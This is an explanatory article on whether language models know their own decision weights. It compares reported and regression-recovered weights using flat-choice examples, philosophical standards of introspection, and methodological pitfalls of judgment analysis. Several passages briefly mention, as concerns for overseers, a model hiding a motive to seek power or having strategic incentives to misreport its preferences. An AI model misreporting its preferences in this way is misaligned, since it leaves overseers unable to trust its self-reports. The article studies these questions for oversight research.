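# Does a language model know its own preferences? Testing self-reports of decision weights against the human record

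## Decision weights and the question of self-knowledge

People who choose between flats, jobs or loans trade one feature against another. Psychologists have long known how to estimate the weight a person gives each feature from a series of such choices, and they can also ask the person directly. Since 2025, researchers have used both methods with language models, the systems behind chatbots. They want to know whether a model's description of its own preferences matches its choices, and whether a match amounts to self-knowledge.

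Suppose a model is helping someone find a flat. The user asks the model which feature matters most to it, and it answers that quiet does. The user can test this answer by showing the model a hundred pairs of flats, some where the quieter flat is smaller and some where it is further from the station, and recording which flat it picks. If the model keeps choosing the noisier flat for a few extra square metres, its answer was wrong.

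### The weighted-sum rule

An attribute is a respect in which the options differ, such as the size or noise level of a flat. A decision weight is how strongly a difference on one attribute pushes the choice, given a stated range for that attribute. The range has to come into it because decibels and square metres have no common unit. The usual remedy is to rescale each attribute so that the bottom of its range counts as 0 and the top as 1. If wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the value a flat has on it, the flat's score is

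score(x) = Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Under the weighted-sum rule, the chooser takes the option with the higher score. The table below shows one choice for someone who likes space, strongly dislikes noise and mildly dislikes walking. Each cell lists the flat's original value, the rescaled value, and the rescaled value times the weight.

| Attribute | Range | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
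| Size | 30 to 90 m² | +50 | 54 m² → 0.4 → +20 | 78 m² → 0.8 → +40 |
| Noise level | 30 to 70 dB | −100 | 40 dB → 0.25 → −25 | 54 dB → 0.6 → −60 |
| Walk to the station | 0 to 20 min | −30 | 12 min → 0.6 → −18 | 4 min → 0.2 → −6 |
| Score | | | −23 | −26 |

The chooser takes flat A. Both scores are negative, but only the gap between them matters. Flat B leads by 20 points on size and 12 on the walk, but flat A leads by 35 on noise, so flat A comes out 3 points ahead. If the noise weight were −90 instead of −100, flat A's lead on noise would shrink to 31.5 points, less than the 32 it loses elsewhere, and the chooser would take flat B. An observer can learn a good deal about someone's weights from a choice this close, but very little when one flat is better in every respect.

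The weights also depend on the ranges. If the noise range ran from 30 to 110 decibels, the same 14-decibel gap would cover half as much of it, and the chooser would need a weight of −200 to make the same choices. So "quiet matters most to me" means that going from the quietest flat in the range to the loudest changes the score more than going from one end of the range to the other on any other attribute.

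Recovered weights are the weights a researcher estimates from a set of actual choices, usually by regression. Reported weights are the weights the chooser claims to use. Weight accuracy is the agreement between the two, usually measured as a correlation, where 1 means the reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the recovered ones.

### Accuracy, consistency and access

Accuracy is the easiest property of a self-report to test, and a model that chooses well can still report its weights inaccurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with random weights on five attributes. The training examples showed which option each character picked but never stated the weights. Part-way through training, the model already chose well, and the weights recovered from its choices had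 a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones. Its reported weights had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the recovered ones. After more training of the same kind, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

A preference is consistent if it stays the same when someone changes the wording, the order of the options, the context or the way of asking. A model can report its preferences accurately without having consistent ones. Suppose the flat-hunting model gives most weight to noise when the flats are listed as columns of figures, and to size when they are described in an estate agent's prose. Its reports might match its choices perfectly in both formats, but quiet would not be what matters most to it in both. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, if it picks the largest flat under every wording and always claims to care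 about quiet. Reports can be unstable too. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* records self-reports from GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that shifted when only the framing changed, while a control condition produced no reliable shift.

Another question is access, meaning whether the report comes from whatever drives the choice. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, compare this with a person who has read in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person can correctly guess that they are using the heuristic now without noticing it in their own thinking. A model could do the same with flats. Its training text is full of tenants complaining about their neighbours, and from that alone it could produce the answer "quiet".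 If its choices also happen to favour quiet, the report is accurate, and it may be perfectly consistent, but it does not depend on the weight it describes. A researcher could test for this by lowering the noise weight inside the model. If the model still answered "quiet", the answer had some other source.

Atkinson and colleagues call a report "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes, and raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model that reports accurately by an ungrounded route. A report can also be grounded and wrong. Suppose a model's answer draws on the same state that makes it avoid noisy flats, but it gives noise a weight of +100, because noise matters a lot, when the scale calls for −100. Changing that state would change the number, so the report is grounded even though its sign is wrong. A model can also have access to its preferences without those preferences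 being consistent. If its taste reverses with the format of the listing, it could still give a grounded report of its taste in each format.

These distinctions matter because researchers do conflate accuracy with access. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this result as requiring privileged access, meaning a way of finding out about one's own states that an equally informed outsider lacks. In a passage that Morris and Plunkett quote, Betley and colleagues left open whether the tendency causes the report or the same training data produced both. Their more careful reading is better, since training on risky choices could separately instil a habit of taking risks and a habit of describing oneself as a risk-taker, and the description would be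 equally accurate either way. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise caution that accurate reports of decision weights may reflect stored self-knowledge and involve no monitoring of the choice as it happens.

### Where the question came from

The method is much older than language models. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, trace the field to a 1955 article in which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied a model of visual perception to the judgments of clinical psychologists. One judge rates many cases that vary on several attributes, and a regression of the ratings on the attributes gives the judge's weights. Researchers call this policy capturing or judgment analysis. Stewart (2022) treats the two as names for the same procedure and objects to a third name that had begun to circulate. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic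 Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that the regression may predict a judge's verdicts well without copying the mental steps that led to them. The recovered weights summarise the judge's behaviour, but they may not correspond to anything inside the judge.

Researchers could then compare the estimated weights with the judge's own account. Doherty and colleagues describe a case from the Dow Chemical Company. After a bitter three-month strike there in 1971, three negotiators from each side agreed to re-enact the talks. Each rated 25 possible contracts that differed on four issues, including the wage increase and the number of strikers to be recalled, and stated how much weight they gave each issue. The stated weights did not very closely match the weights estimated from the ratings. The negotiators were also wrongly confident that they understood their counterparts' priorities. Six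 people are a small sample, and 25 ratings are few for estimating a person's weights, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates.

A few years later, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments, a claim that shaped the debate for decades. More recent work has been more favorable to human self-reports, notably *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison of recovered and reported weights to language models.

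### What an experimenter does to a model

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and produces more text a small piece at a time. In one prompt, Atkinson and colleagues ask the model to imagine being Prometheus and to choose between two hotels, described by distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise level and age. The first hotel is nearer, larger, better rated, quieter (37 decibels against 46) and newer. It is better by ordinary standards, but a Prometheus with random weights may well prefer the second. The model answers with a single letter. In a different prompt, they describe hotels in the same way and ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100.

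The context window is the text a model can draw on while it answers, which includes the prompt and everything earlier in the conversation, including the model's own replies. If a model made fifty choices and then reported its weights in the same window, it could infer the weights from those choices, as any outside observer could. Atkinson and colleagues therefore put each choice and each report in a separate window.

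The model's parameters, billions of numbers set by training, carry over from one window to the next. Engineers also call these numbers "weights", but a decision weight is a fact about how a model chooses, and it need not correspond to any single parameter. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which changes how the model behaves by adjusting its parameters. Experimenters use it to teach a model new decision weights, called instilled weights, through example choices alone. Native weights are the ones a model uses in a kind of choice for which the experimenter instilled none, as when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about flats.

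Fine-tuning all of a large model's parameters is expensive. A cheaper method is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. This also helps researchers, because the adapter contains everything that the new training added. They can switch off parts of it and see whether the model's choices change, its reports change, or both.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. The largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues used has 64. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it, and the numbers it computes for a particular piece of text are its activations. Activations differ with every prompt, even though the model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use. When researchers speak of an internal state that drives a choice, they usually mean a pattern in the activations, and with an open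 model they can alter that pattern and see what follows. Nobody can do that to a person with anything like the same precision, so the question of access is hard to settle in people but can at least be studied by experiment in models.

### Why the answer matters

People who oversee AI systems would like to be able to ask them why they act as they do. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training models to describe themselves could reveal dangerous influences, such as a motive to seek power. When a model chooses between flats, one could observe its behaviour instead of asking. Atkinson and colleagues point to settings where observing behaviour doesn't work, because the output is too long or complicated for a person to follow, the behaviour is too rare to catch, or the claim is only about internal reasoning.

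In those settings, access matters more than a good score on past tests. Morris and Plunkett argue that a stored fact such as "I am risk-seeking" may fail in circumstances unlike the training, because training cannot supply such facts for every context. They argue that a report that depends on the state itself could still track it. In the case of the flats, a model that has only stored "quiet matters most to me" may keep repeating it after later training has changed its taste. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how the two mechanisms ought to work, and Morris and Plunkett offer no experiment comparing them. Access also would not make a model honest about its preferences. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, count strategic incentives to misreport among the problems that any such scheme must address.

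Perez and Long want to use self-reports for a different purpose, as evidence on whether AI systems have desires, preferences or experiences that would give them moral status, that is, a claim to consideration for their own sake. We can ask people about their desires, but Perez and Long see little reason to treat "I want a glass of water" from a current language model as evidence of one, because its training text is full of humans writing such statements and human raters may have rewarded or discouraged them. They propose training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, hoping that the ability to answer these will carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. They would then check the reports for consistency and for plausible internal causes. They are not confident that this will work.

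The worry about consistency applies here. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) recommends scepticism about claims such as "our AI reports being content" if framing alone can change the report. On MATS's page *Dillon Plunkett*, Plunkett, who is chief scientist at Eleos AI Research, lists possible projects for research fellows, including the question of when and why models' reported and revealed preferences diverge. A model's taste in flats has little moral importance, but an outsider can work out from its choices what it should report, and nobody yet knows how to do that for contentment. If a model cannot accurately report the weight it gives to noise, its report on whether it is content is very weak evidence.

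## Choosing a standard for self-knowledge

Suppose the flat-hunting model reports that quiet matters most to it, and a hundred of its choices between flats are consistent with that report. Whether the model knows its own preference still depends on what knowledge requires, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. The same behaviour can therefore meet one standard and fail another.

Five imaginary models make the differences easier to see. Each of them gives the answer "quiet".

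- The lucky guesser picks an attribute at random. It does put quiet first, so this time the answer is true.
- The crowd follower answers with whatever most tenants want. Its own choices happen to agree with theirs.
- The repeater's training text described it as a model that puts quiet first. The description is true, and the model repeats it.
- The simulator works out, without writing anything down, which flat it would take in several imagined pairs. The quieter one keeps winning, and the model reports that.
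- The self-binder gives noise and size about equal weight at the moment of asking. Once it has answered "quiet", the answer stays in its context window, and from then on it picks the quieter flats.

### Standards drawn from people

Under the least demanding standard, a report counts as knowledge if it is true and comes from a process that usually gives true reports. The lucky guesser fails because it would probably be wrong next time. The repeater and the simulator pass. The crowd follower passes only where its tastes are ordinary; if an experimenter had taught it random weights, its answer would be no more reliable than a guess. The self-binder's answer is false when given but correctly predicts its later choices, so it passes as a forecast if the model usually keeps to its answers. People who defend this standard accept reports from such different processes because the source of a belief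 often makes no difference to its use. A woman who has read in her medical notes that she is allergic to penicillin knows about her allergy, and a tenant who wants to predict the model's recommendations can use a true answer from any source.

Many philosophers think this leaves out whatever is special about knowing one's own mind. Drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. You can tell whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, warns that the familiar claim of privileged access needs "untwining", and it does combine at least two ideas. One is that your way of finding out about your own mind differs from everyone else's, and the other is that it is more secure.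 The first can be true without the second, since a man may have a way of noticing his own jealousy that nobody else has and still be worse at noticing it than his wife.

If privileged access only requires a way of finding out that differs from an outsider's, the simulator has it, because an outsider who reads the same prompt cannot run the same simulation. The repeater does not have it, because anyone who had read its training text could repeat the same sentence. Defenders of the standard are content to exclude the repeater because they want a model's answer to add something to what outsiders can already find out.

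Singh and colleagues describe one family of theories of how such access might work, on which a system knows its own state by having a further, higher-order state that represents it. David Armstrong and William Lycan modelled this on perception, as an inner sense that scans the mind. David Rosenthal modelled it on thought, as a belief about the first-order state. In the case of the flats, the first-order state is whatever makes noise count heavily against a flat, and the higher-order state would represent that noise counts heavily. The simulator need not have a higher-order state, because it can answer by looking only at imagined flats and which of them win. The repeater is harder to classify. Its stored sentence is about its own weights, as a higher-order belief would be, but nothing in the model monitors those weights, so an inner-sense theorist would reject it. None of the five clearly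 passes. Defenders of these theories accept this result because they want to distinguish systems that represent their own condition from the many devices that only carry information about it.

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, denies that people have any such sense for their beliefs and wants, though he allows it for perceptions and mental images. On his account, people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, using the same capacity they use to work out what others think and want. The interpretation is fast and unconscious, which would explain why self-knowledge seems direct. As evidence, he cites the many cases of confabulation, in which people sincerely attribute to themselves attitudes they do not have. If he is right, self-knowledge is a good interpretation of the evidence about oneself. The simulator has such evidence in its imagined choices. The repeater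 has it too if the description came from someone in a position to know, since we often learn what other people want by being told. The crowd follower has only weak evidence, because it may not resemble the crowd. Carruthers writes about people and proposes no test for models, but if people know their preferences only in this way, it would be odd to hold a model to a higher standard.

Other philosophers think people know their own minds by looking outward. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the clouds, not yourself. Philosophers call such questions transparent, and Byrne extends the idea to wants. In an earlier article he observed that he could find out whether he preferred beer or wine by attending to the beer and the wine. He proposes, roughly, that people infer what they want from what they judge desirable. This is appealing because it explains how someone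 can answer at once, without studying their own behaviour or using a special inner sense.

The method can hardly fail for belief, since anyone who concludes that it will rain thereby believes it. It is less reliable for wants, since a smoker can judge that it would be good to stop and have no desire to. Similarly, when asked to speak for Prometheus, the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained might judge the nearer and quieter hotel better and infer a preference that its choices contradict. The method works only if considering the options uses the same weights that determine the choice. When it does, transparency comes close to simulation, and the simulator passes. The crowd follower fails because it considers the tenants instead of the flats.

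Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book on self-knowledge, also starts from transparency but draws a different lesson. He separates theoretical questions about one's mind from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a feeling that was already there, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Moran calls a statement of belief an avowal when the speaker settles the belief by weighing the reasons for and against it. An avowal has authority because the speaker has made up their mind and takes responsibility for the result. Other people lack this authority, even if they have excellent evidence about the speaker, because they cannot make that decision for them.

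On this account, stating a preference can partly make it so, and the self-binder is the only one of the five with a chance of passing. The simulator predicts its choices and the repeater relies on testimony, so both treat the preference as something to discover. The self-binder's answer must not only change its later choices but also be a conclusion from reasons, perhaps that noise ruins sleep while a small kitchen is only a nuisance. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model can take over another model's conversation history and continue as if it had been in that conversation. An experimenter could therefore test part of this requirement by writing "quiet" into the context window as though the self-binder had answered it. If the later choices shifted as much as they do after the self-binder's own answer, the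 text would explain the shift, and there would be no sign that the model's own deliberation had contributed.

Moran claims that his account covers desires as well as beliefs and intentions. Webber (2016) objects that deliberation can settle a desire only if one already knows one's desires in some other way. This objection is plausible for decision weights. A tenant deciding how much weight to give noise would ordinarily consider how much it bothers her, which she has to know before she deliberates. Sartre's gambler, whom Moran discusses, suggests another limit. He has resolved to stop and can sincerely avow it, but his record suggests that he will gamble again tonight. A model that answers "quiet" for good reasons but keeps choosing large flats is in the same position, and an assessor would be right to mark its report wrong.

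### Definitions written for language models

Papers on language models usually define introspection rather than knowledge, but introspection is only one way to know something about oneself. The repeater may know its preference from a trustworthy source, without introspecting, just as people know their blood group.

Comșa and Shanahan propose a lightweight definition of introspection. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process leads from that state or mechanism to the report. This definition excludes mimicry of human self-reports. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They attributed this description to training text in which people describe how they write.

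They do accept a more modest case. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the model has no direct access to it. Gemini correctly judged its temperature to be low after writing a plain fact about elephants at a low setting, and high after writing about hordes stampeding for love at a high setting. The setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgment, and this causal link is enough to meet their definition. They offer these examples as illustrations and say that the judgments are not always right.

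Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too permissive. Suppose you have a fever and someone takes your temperature while you are asleep. If you read the thermometer when you wake and report the fever, your report is accurate and was caused by the fever, but you have not introspected. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Introspection may still make mistakes. Gemini's judgment of its sampling temperature does not qualify, because another model can read the sentence about stampeding hordes equally well, and in their experiments models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

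Comșa and Shanahan could easily accept the thermometer case, because they align their definition with theories like Carruthers's, on which people know their own minds by much the same means as they know other people's. The dispute is about what introspection is for. Song and colleagues want it to replace an outside evaluator, and a report that any evaluator could have produced is useless for that purpose.

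Whether a model has privileged access to its decision weights depends on what the outside observer it is compared with may do. Aoki and colleagues define strict privileged access as access to a quantity encoded in the model's internal states that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover. But a model's choices are output texts, so an observer with enough of them can estimate the weights by regression. Discussing earlier work on decision weights, Singh and colleagues likewise say that a model has privileged access to its weights compared with an observer who sees only a single conversation, but not compared with one who may sample its choices.

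Song and colleagues' definition compares how much computation each process takes. If the simulator can imagine ten pairs of flats with less computation than an outsider needs to show it ten pairs, it may have an advantage. The definition must also exclude, though they do not say so, an outsider who simply asks the model what it prefers and believes the answer. If that counted as a rival process, no model would ever qualify.

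Atkinson and colleagues exclude the outsider from their definition. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate, which they call faithful, and grounded, so their correct confabulator does not qualify. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests grounding by whether changing the property would change the report. The repeater fails because it would still answer "quiet" after someone lowered its noise weight. The simulator passes because a lower weight would change the imagined choices and therefore its answer.

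Gemini's judgment of its temperature would pass that test too, since a different setting would have produced a different sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore adds a condition of internality, under which the state's influence on the report may not run through the model's own output. It also requires metacognitive representation, which means the model must have registered the fact about its state before or while reporting it. For example, an impulse to say "love" that just comes out as the word "love" does not meet this condition.

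Singh and colleagues use a similar requirement in their definition, which combines privileged access with second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing. They compare this with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They argue that the simulator fails because it can get its answer from a first-order computation. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size also fails. The rule might be right every time, but it works like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature without monitoring anything.

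They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, but they list some evidence that would help. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and it should track the abnormality itself rather than a cue that usually accompanies it. Other processes in the model should also use it as information about the model. For example, a flat-hunting model might warn a tenant that its recommendation depends heavily on quiet. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose definition Comșa and Shanahan quote, include this last requirement in their definition of introspection. They say a system has to represent its current states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

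The table applies the main standards to the five models. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, because the works discuss only a few such cases.

| Standard | Lucky guesser | Crowd follower | Repeater | Simulator | Self-binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable true report | No | If its tastes are ordinary | Yes | Yes | As a forecast |
| Privileged access | No | No | No | Yes | No |
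| Inner sense or higher-order representation | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Self-interpretation (Carruthers) | No | Weak evidence | If the source is good | Yes | Only after answering |
| Transparency (Byrne) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Commitment (Moran) | No | No | No | No | If it answered for reasons |
| Causal link (Comșa and Shanahan) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Advantage at equal cost (Song and colleagues) | No | No | No | If cheaper than sampling its choices | No |
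| Faithfulness and grounding (Atkinson and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged access and second-order computation (Singh and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |

Faithfulness plus grounding is the best working standard for assessing a model's preferences. It excludes the repeater, whose stored answer can go out of date, and admits the simulator, whose answer would stay up to date. Researchers can also test it by experiment. Second-order computation matters for claims that a model is aware of its own states, but it matters less to an overseer, who would find even the crude activation alarm useful if it always went off at the right time.

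The weakness of this standard is that an assessor who follows it will mark the self-binder wrong for deciding what it wants when asked, which people do constantly. The assessor can fix this by recovering the weights both before and after the report, and leaving the report in the context window for the later choices.

### If a preference is only a pattern in behaviour

Talk of grounding suggests that a preference is something inside the model that a report can describe. On a dispositional view, a preference is a tendency to behave in certain ways, whatever mechanism produces it. Freedman and Toni (2026) adopt a version of this view from Schwitzgebel in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. In their version, a system counts as having a belief if what it does and would do forms the right stable pattern. By the same reasoning, a model prefers quiet if it would choose the quieter flat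 across a wide range of cases.

Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most to each choice. A regression fitted to one set of choices predicted about 80 per cent of the choices in another. The attribute the model named matched the one identified by the regression only about 61 per cent of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they were not naming attributes at random. Some of the mismatch may come from the regression, which is only an approximation. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models behave as if they had priorities but have limited ability to put them into words.

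If a preference is a pattern of choices, knowing it means knowing how one would choose, including between flats one has never seen. There is then no single item for an inner sense to detect, and an observer who sees enough of the model's choices can know the preference as well as the model does. The model may still be able to learn its preference faster, by simulating choices, and it may be able to make its choices match its answer, as the self-binder does.

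If a preference is a pattern of choices, grounding becomes a question about the mechanism that produces the pattern. Two models that make the same choices through different mechanisms have the same preference, so a researcher who changed a model's mechanism without changing its choices would have no reason to expect a correct report to change.

On the view that Freedman and Toni describe, a system's words are part of its pattern of behaviour, along with its actions. If a model answers "quiet" but picks large flats, a dispositionalist might conclude that it has no clear preference, while someone else would see a clear preference and a false report. The dispositionalist's conclusion fits plenty of people, but it makes reports harder to score, because the report then partly determines the preference it is supposed to describe. An assessor can avoid this problem by defining the preference through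 choices alone, as recovered weights do.

### Self-knowledge without consciousness

Meeting any of these standards would not show that a model has conscious experience, although in people such experience usually accompanies reports about the mind. Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying experience, and they presume that a model judging its own temperature has no conscious experience while it does so. They point out that research on people often conflates what it feels like to be in a state with the cognitive steps that lead to a report of it. The definitions for models all concern the steps. A noise weight could shape a model's report, and do so with less computation than an outsider would need to estimate the weight, whether or not the model feels anything.

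Even a test for higher-order representation would not by itself show that a model is conscious. Rosenthal and Lycan used higher-order representation to explain what makes a mental state conscious, so someone who accepts their theories would take a model that represented its own decision weights as a serious candidate for consciousness. That conclusion depends on their theories as well as the test results, and a reader who thinks that consciousness requires a living body could accept the same results without drawing it.

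Failing the test would not settle whether a model is conscious either. People in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed often misreported what had influenced their judgments, and nobody supposes they were unconscious at the time.

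## Recovering decision weights from choices

Researchers who define a model's preferences by its choices can check the model's self-report against weights estimated from those choices. But if they estimate the weights badly, even a model that reports its preferences perfectly will seem not to know them. The same is true of people, and some of the older evidence that people lack insight into their own judgments may have this flaw.

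### The procedure

The researcher first creates options whose attributes vary independently. If the quieter flats are always the smaller ones, a tenant who keeps choosing them may like quiet or dislike space, and no analysis of the choices can determine which. Atkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing each value at random from the attribute's range.

Then the researcher collects choices. Some choosers lean towards whichever option comes first, so the order should be random. Morris and colleagues also shuffled the rows of the table describing each pair of homes, and made participants wait seven seconds before answering so that they would read the table. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models each choice in a fresh context window, and set the temperature to zero so that each model gave its most probable answer.

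Next, the researcher takes the difference between the options on each attribute, rescaled by the range as before. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of options A and B on attribute i, the rescaled difference is

dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

A logistic regression links these differences to the probability that the chooser takes A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢdᵢ))

Suppose the weight on size is 2.0 and the weight on noise is −1.0. Flat A is larger by half of the size range and noisier by a fifth of the noise range. The weighted sum is 2.0 × 0.5 + (−1.0) × 0.2 = 0.8, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. A chooser who followed the weighted-sum rule exactly would take A every time. The logistic version allows for lapses, and for more of them when the options are close in value.

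The software estimates the weights from the recorded choices by finding the set that makes those choices most probable. The weights in the example score 0.69 if the chooser took flat A and 0.31 if the chooser took flat B. Multiplying a set's scores over all the choices gives its overall fit.

Doubling both weights would raise the sum to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. The chooser would trade size against quiet at the same rate, but would depart from that rate less often. So the ratios between fitted weights show the trade-offs, and the overall size of the weights shows how closely the chooser keeps to them. If the chooser never departs from them, larger weights always fit better and there is no best value. Plunkett and colleagues deal with this by assuming in advance that each weight is probably small (a normal distribution around zero, with a variance of 1). Atkinson and colleagues use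 a penalty on large weights that amounts to the same assumption. They then rescale the weights so that the largest has a magnitude of 100, to match the scale of the reports.

The last step is to test the equation on choices that were not used to fit it, because an equation with many weights can closely match the choices it was fitted to just by fitting their chance variation. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1976 study of 16 managers of insurance agencies, who judged job applicants on 66 attributes. The researchers used 200 case files to build the profiles and kept another 160 for testing. On the test cases, the correlation between the equation's predictions and the manager's judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across managers. With 66 weights and only 200 cases, the correlations on the original profiles would have been a poor guide to how well the equations predicted new judgments.

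It also helps to fit the weights separately on two halves of the choices and see whether they agree. *JudgeProfile* (2026) does this for language models that judge which of two items is better. After a correction for the smaller number of judgments in each half, the correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986 across models. The average correlation between weights from different models was only 0.609, so the method was measuring something particular to each model.

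### Weights and ranges

A researcher could skip the rescaling and enter rent in pounds. Suppose the regression then gives rent a coefficient of −0.01 per pound. That number alone does not show whether rent matters much. To get a normalised weight, the researcher multiplies it by the range of rents in the study. The weight is −1 if rents ran from £950 to £1,050, and −10 if they ran from £500 to £1,500.

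Suppose the same tenant has a weight of 3 on size in both studies. Size matters more to her than rent in the first study and less in the second, although she would pay the same extra rent for another square metre in both. If she says that rent matters most, she is wrong about the first set of flats and right about the second.

This can produce a mismatch that has nothing to do with self-knowledge. Plunkett et al. and Atkinson et al. ask for weights with prompts that show two options but don't state the ranges. A model can learn the ranges for an instilled preference from its training examples, but it may have to assume them for a native one. If it assumes rents vary by £1,000 when they vary by £100, it will overstate the weight on rent. Stating the ranges in the prompt would remove the problem.

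### Correlated attributes

Outside an experiment, attributes are rarely independent. Large flats cost more, and central ones are noisier. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) gives a formula for how such overlap affects the precision of a weight in an ordinary linear regression. If the other attributes account for three quarters of the variation in noise, the standard error of the noise weight (roughly how far the estimate would typically move from one set of cases to another) doubles. The researcher would need about four times as many cases to make up for it.

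Independent attributes also have a drawback: they produce options that nobody would meet, such as a huge, silent, cheap flat next to the station. Egon Brunswik, whose work on perception inspired judgment analysis, argued that the cases in an experiment should resemble the environment the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For a study of self-knowledge, the loss of realism seems worth accepting, because the researcher needs the weights behind these particular choices and the self-report can be about the same choices.

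When attributes do overlap, researchers also disagree about which number should stand for an attribute's importance. They have at least four candidates:

- the raw regression weight, which is the change in the judgment for one more decibel or square metre while the other attributes stay the same
- the standardised weight, which is the change for one standard deviation of the attribute
- the simple correlation between the attribute and the judgments, which ignores the other attributes
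- the semipartial correlation, which reflects what the attribute adds once the others have explained what they can

When attributes are independent, these indices tend to agree on which matter most. When attributes are correlated, the indices can rank them differently. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for the raw weight because it should not depend on how the attributes are correlated in a particular set of cases. For example, how much a tenant dislikes each extra decibel of noise should not change because the estate agent has a different stock of flats. As a test, the study recovered the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation. The raw weights did not change significantly across the patterns, but the other three indices did. With only 14 people, the study could have missed a real change in the raw weights, though the argument for using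 them does not rest on this result alone.

The normalised weights in the studies of language models are raw weights multiplied by a fixed range, so they share this advantage as long as the range stays the same. They may still be the wrong comparison for some reports. Someone who says "noise hardly mattered" may mean that the flats were all about equally quiet. Her report would then be accurate about how much noise explained her choices, but it would not show how much she dislikes each extra decibel. Researchers have to word the question so that it is clear which of the two they want.

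### Too few choices

Beckstead's main concern is the habit of treating a weight that is not statistically significant as a sign that the judge ignored the attribute. In his example with 6 attributes and 30 cases, one attribute has a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146, which misses the usual threshold for significance. But if the true weight were 0.267, a study of this size would fail to detect it 58 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.57, so the judge may have ignored the attribute or given it twice the estimated weight. With 10 more cases of the same kind and the same estimate, the weight would have been significant. Another attribute would have needed about 85 cases.

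A 1978 experiment with livestock judges shows how far this can mislead. Seven experts rated the breeding quality of young female pigs from 128 written descriptions, in which 11 attributes varied independently, and from eight photographs, each judged twice. The researchers counted an attribute as used only if its weight was statistically significant, and concluded that the experts used an average of 10.1 attributes with the descriptions and 0.9 with the photographs. They thought the difference arose because a real pig's characteristics are correlated. Beckstead calculated the effect sizes and found that many attributes were more strongly related to the judgments of the photographs than to those of the descriptions. Each expert had made only 16 judgments of the photographs, too few for these relationships to reach significance.

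If one of those experts had said that he considered ten attributes when looking at the photographs, a comparison with the significant weights would have suggested that he had imagined nine of them. People regularly report using more attributes than are significant in a regression. Part of this gap may be an artefact of the significance threshold, although researchers have taken it as evidence of poor self-insight. In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe the drug haloperidol on the basis of eight symptoms, the average number of symptoms "used" was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on which conventional threshold the researchers applied, so no psychiatrist's report could agree with all three figures. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping every estimated weight and its uncertainty instead of replacing small weights with zeros.

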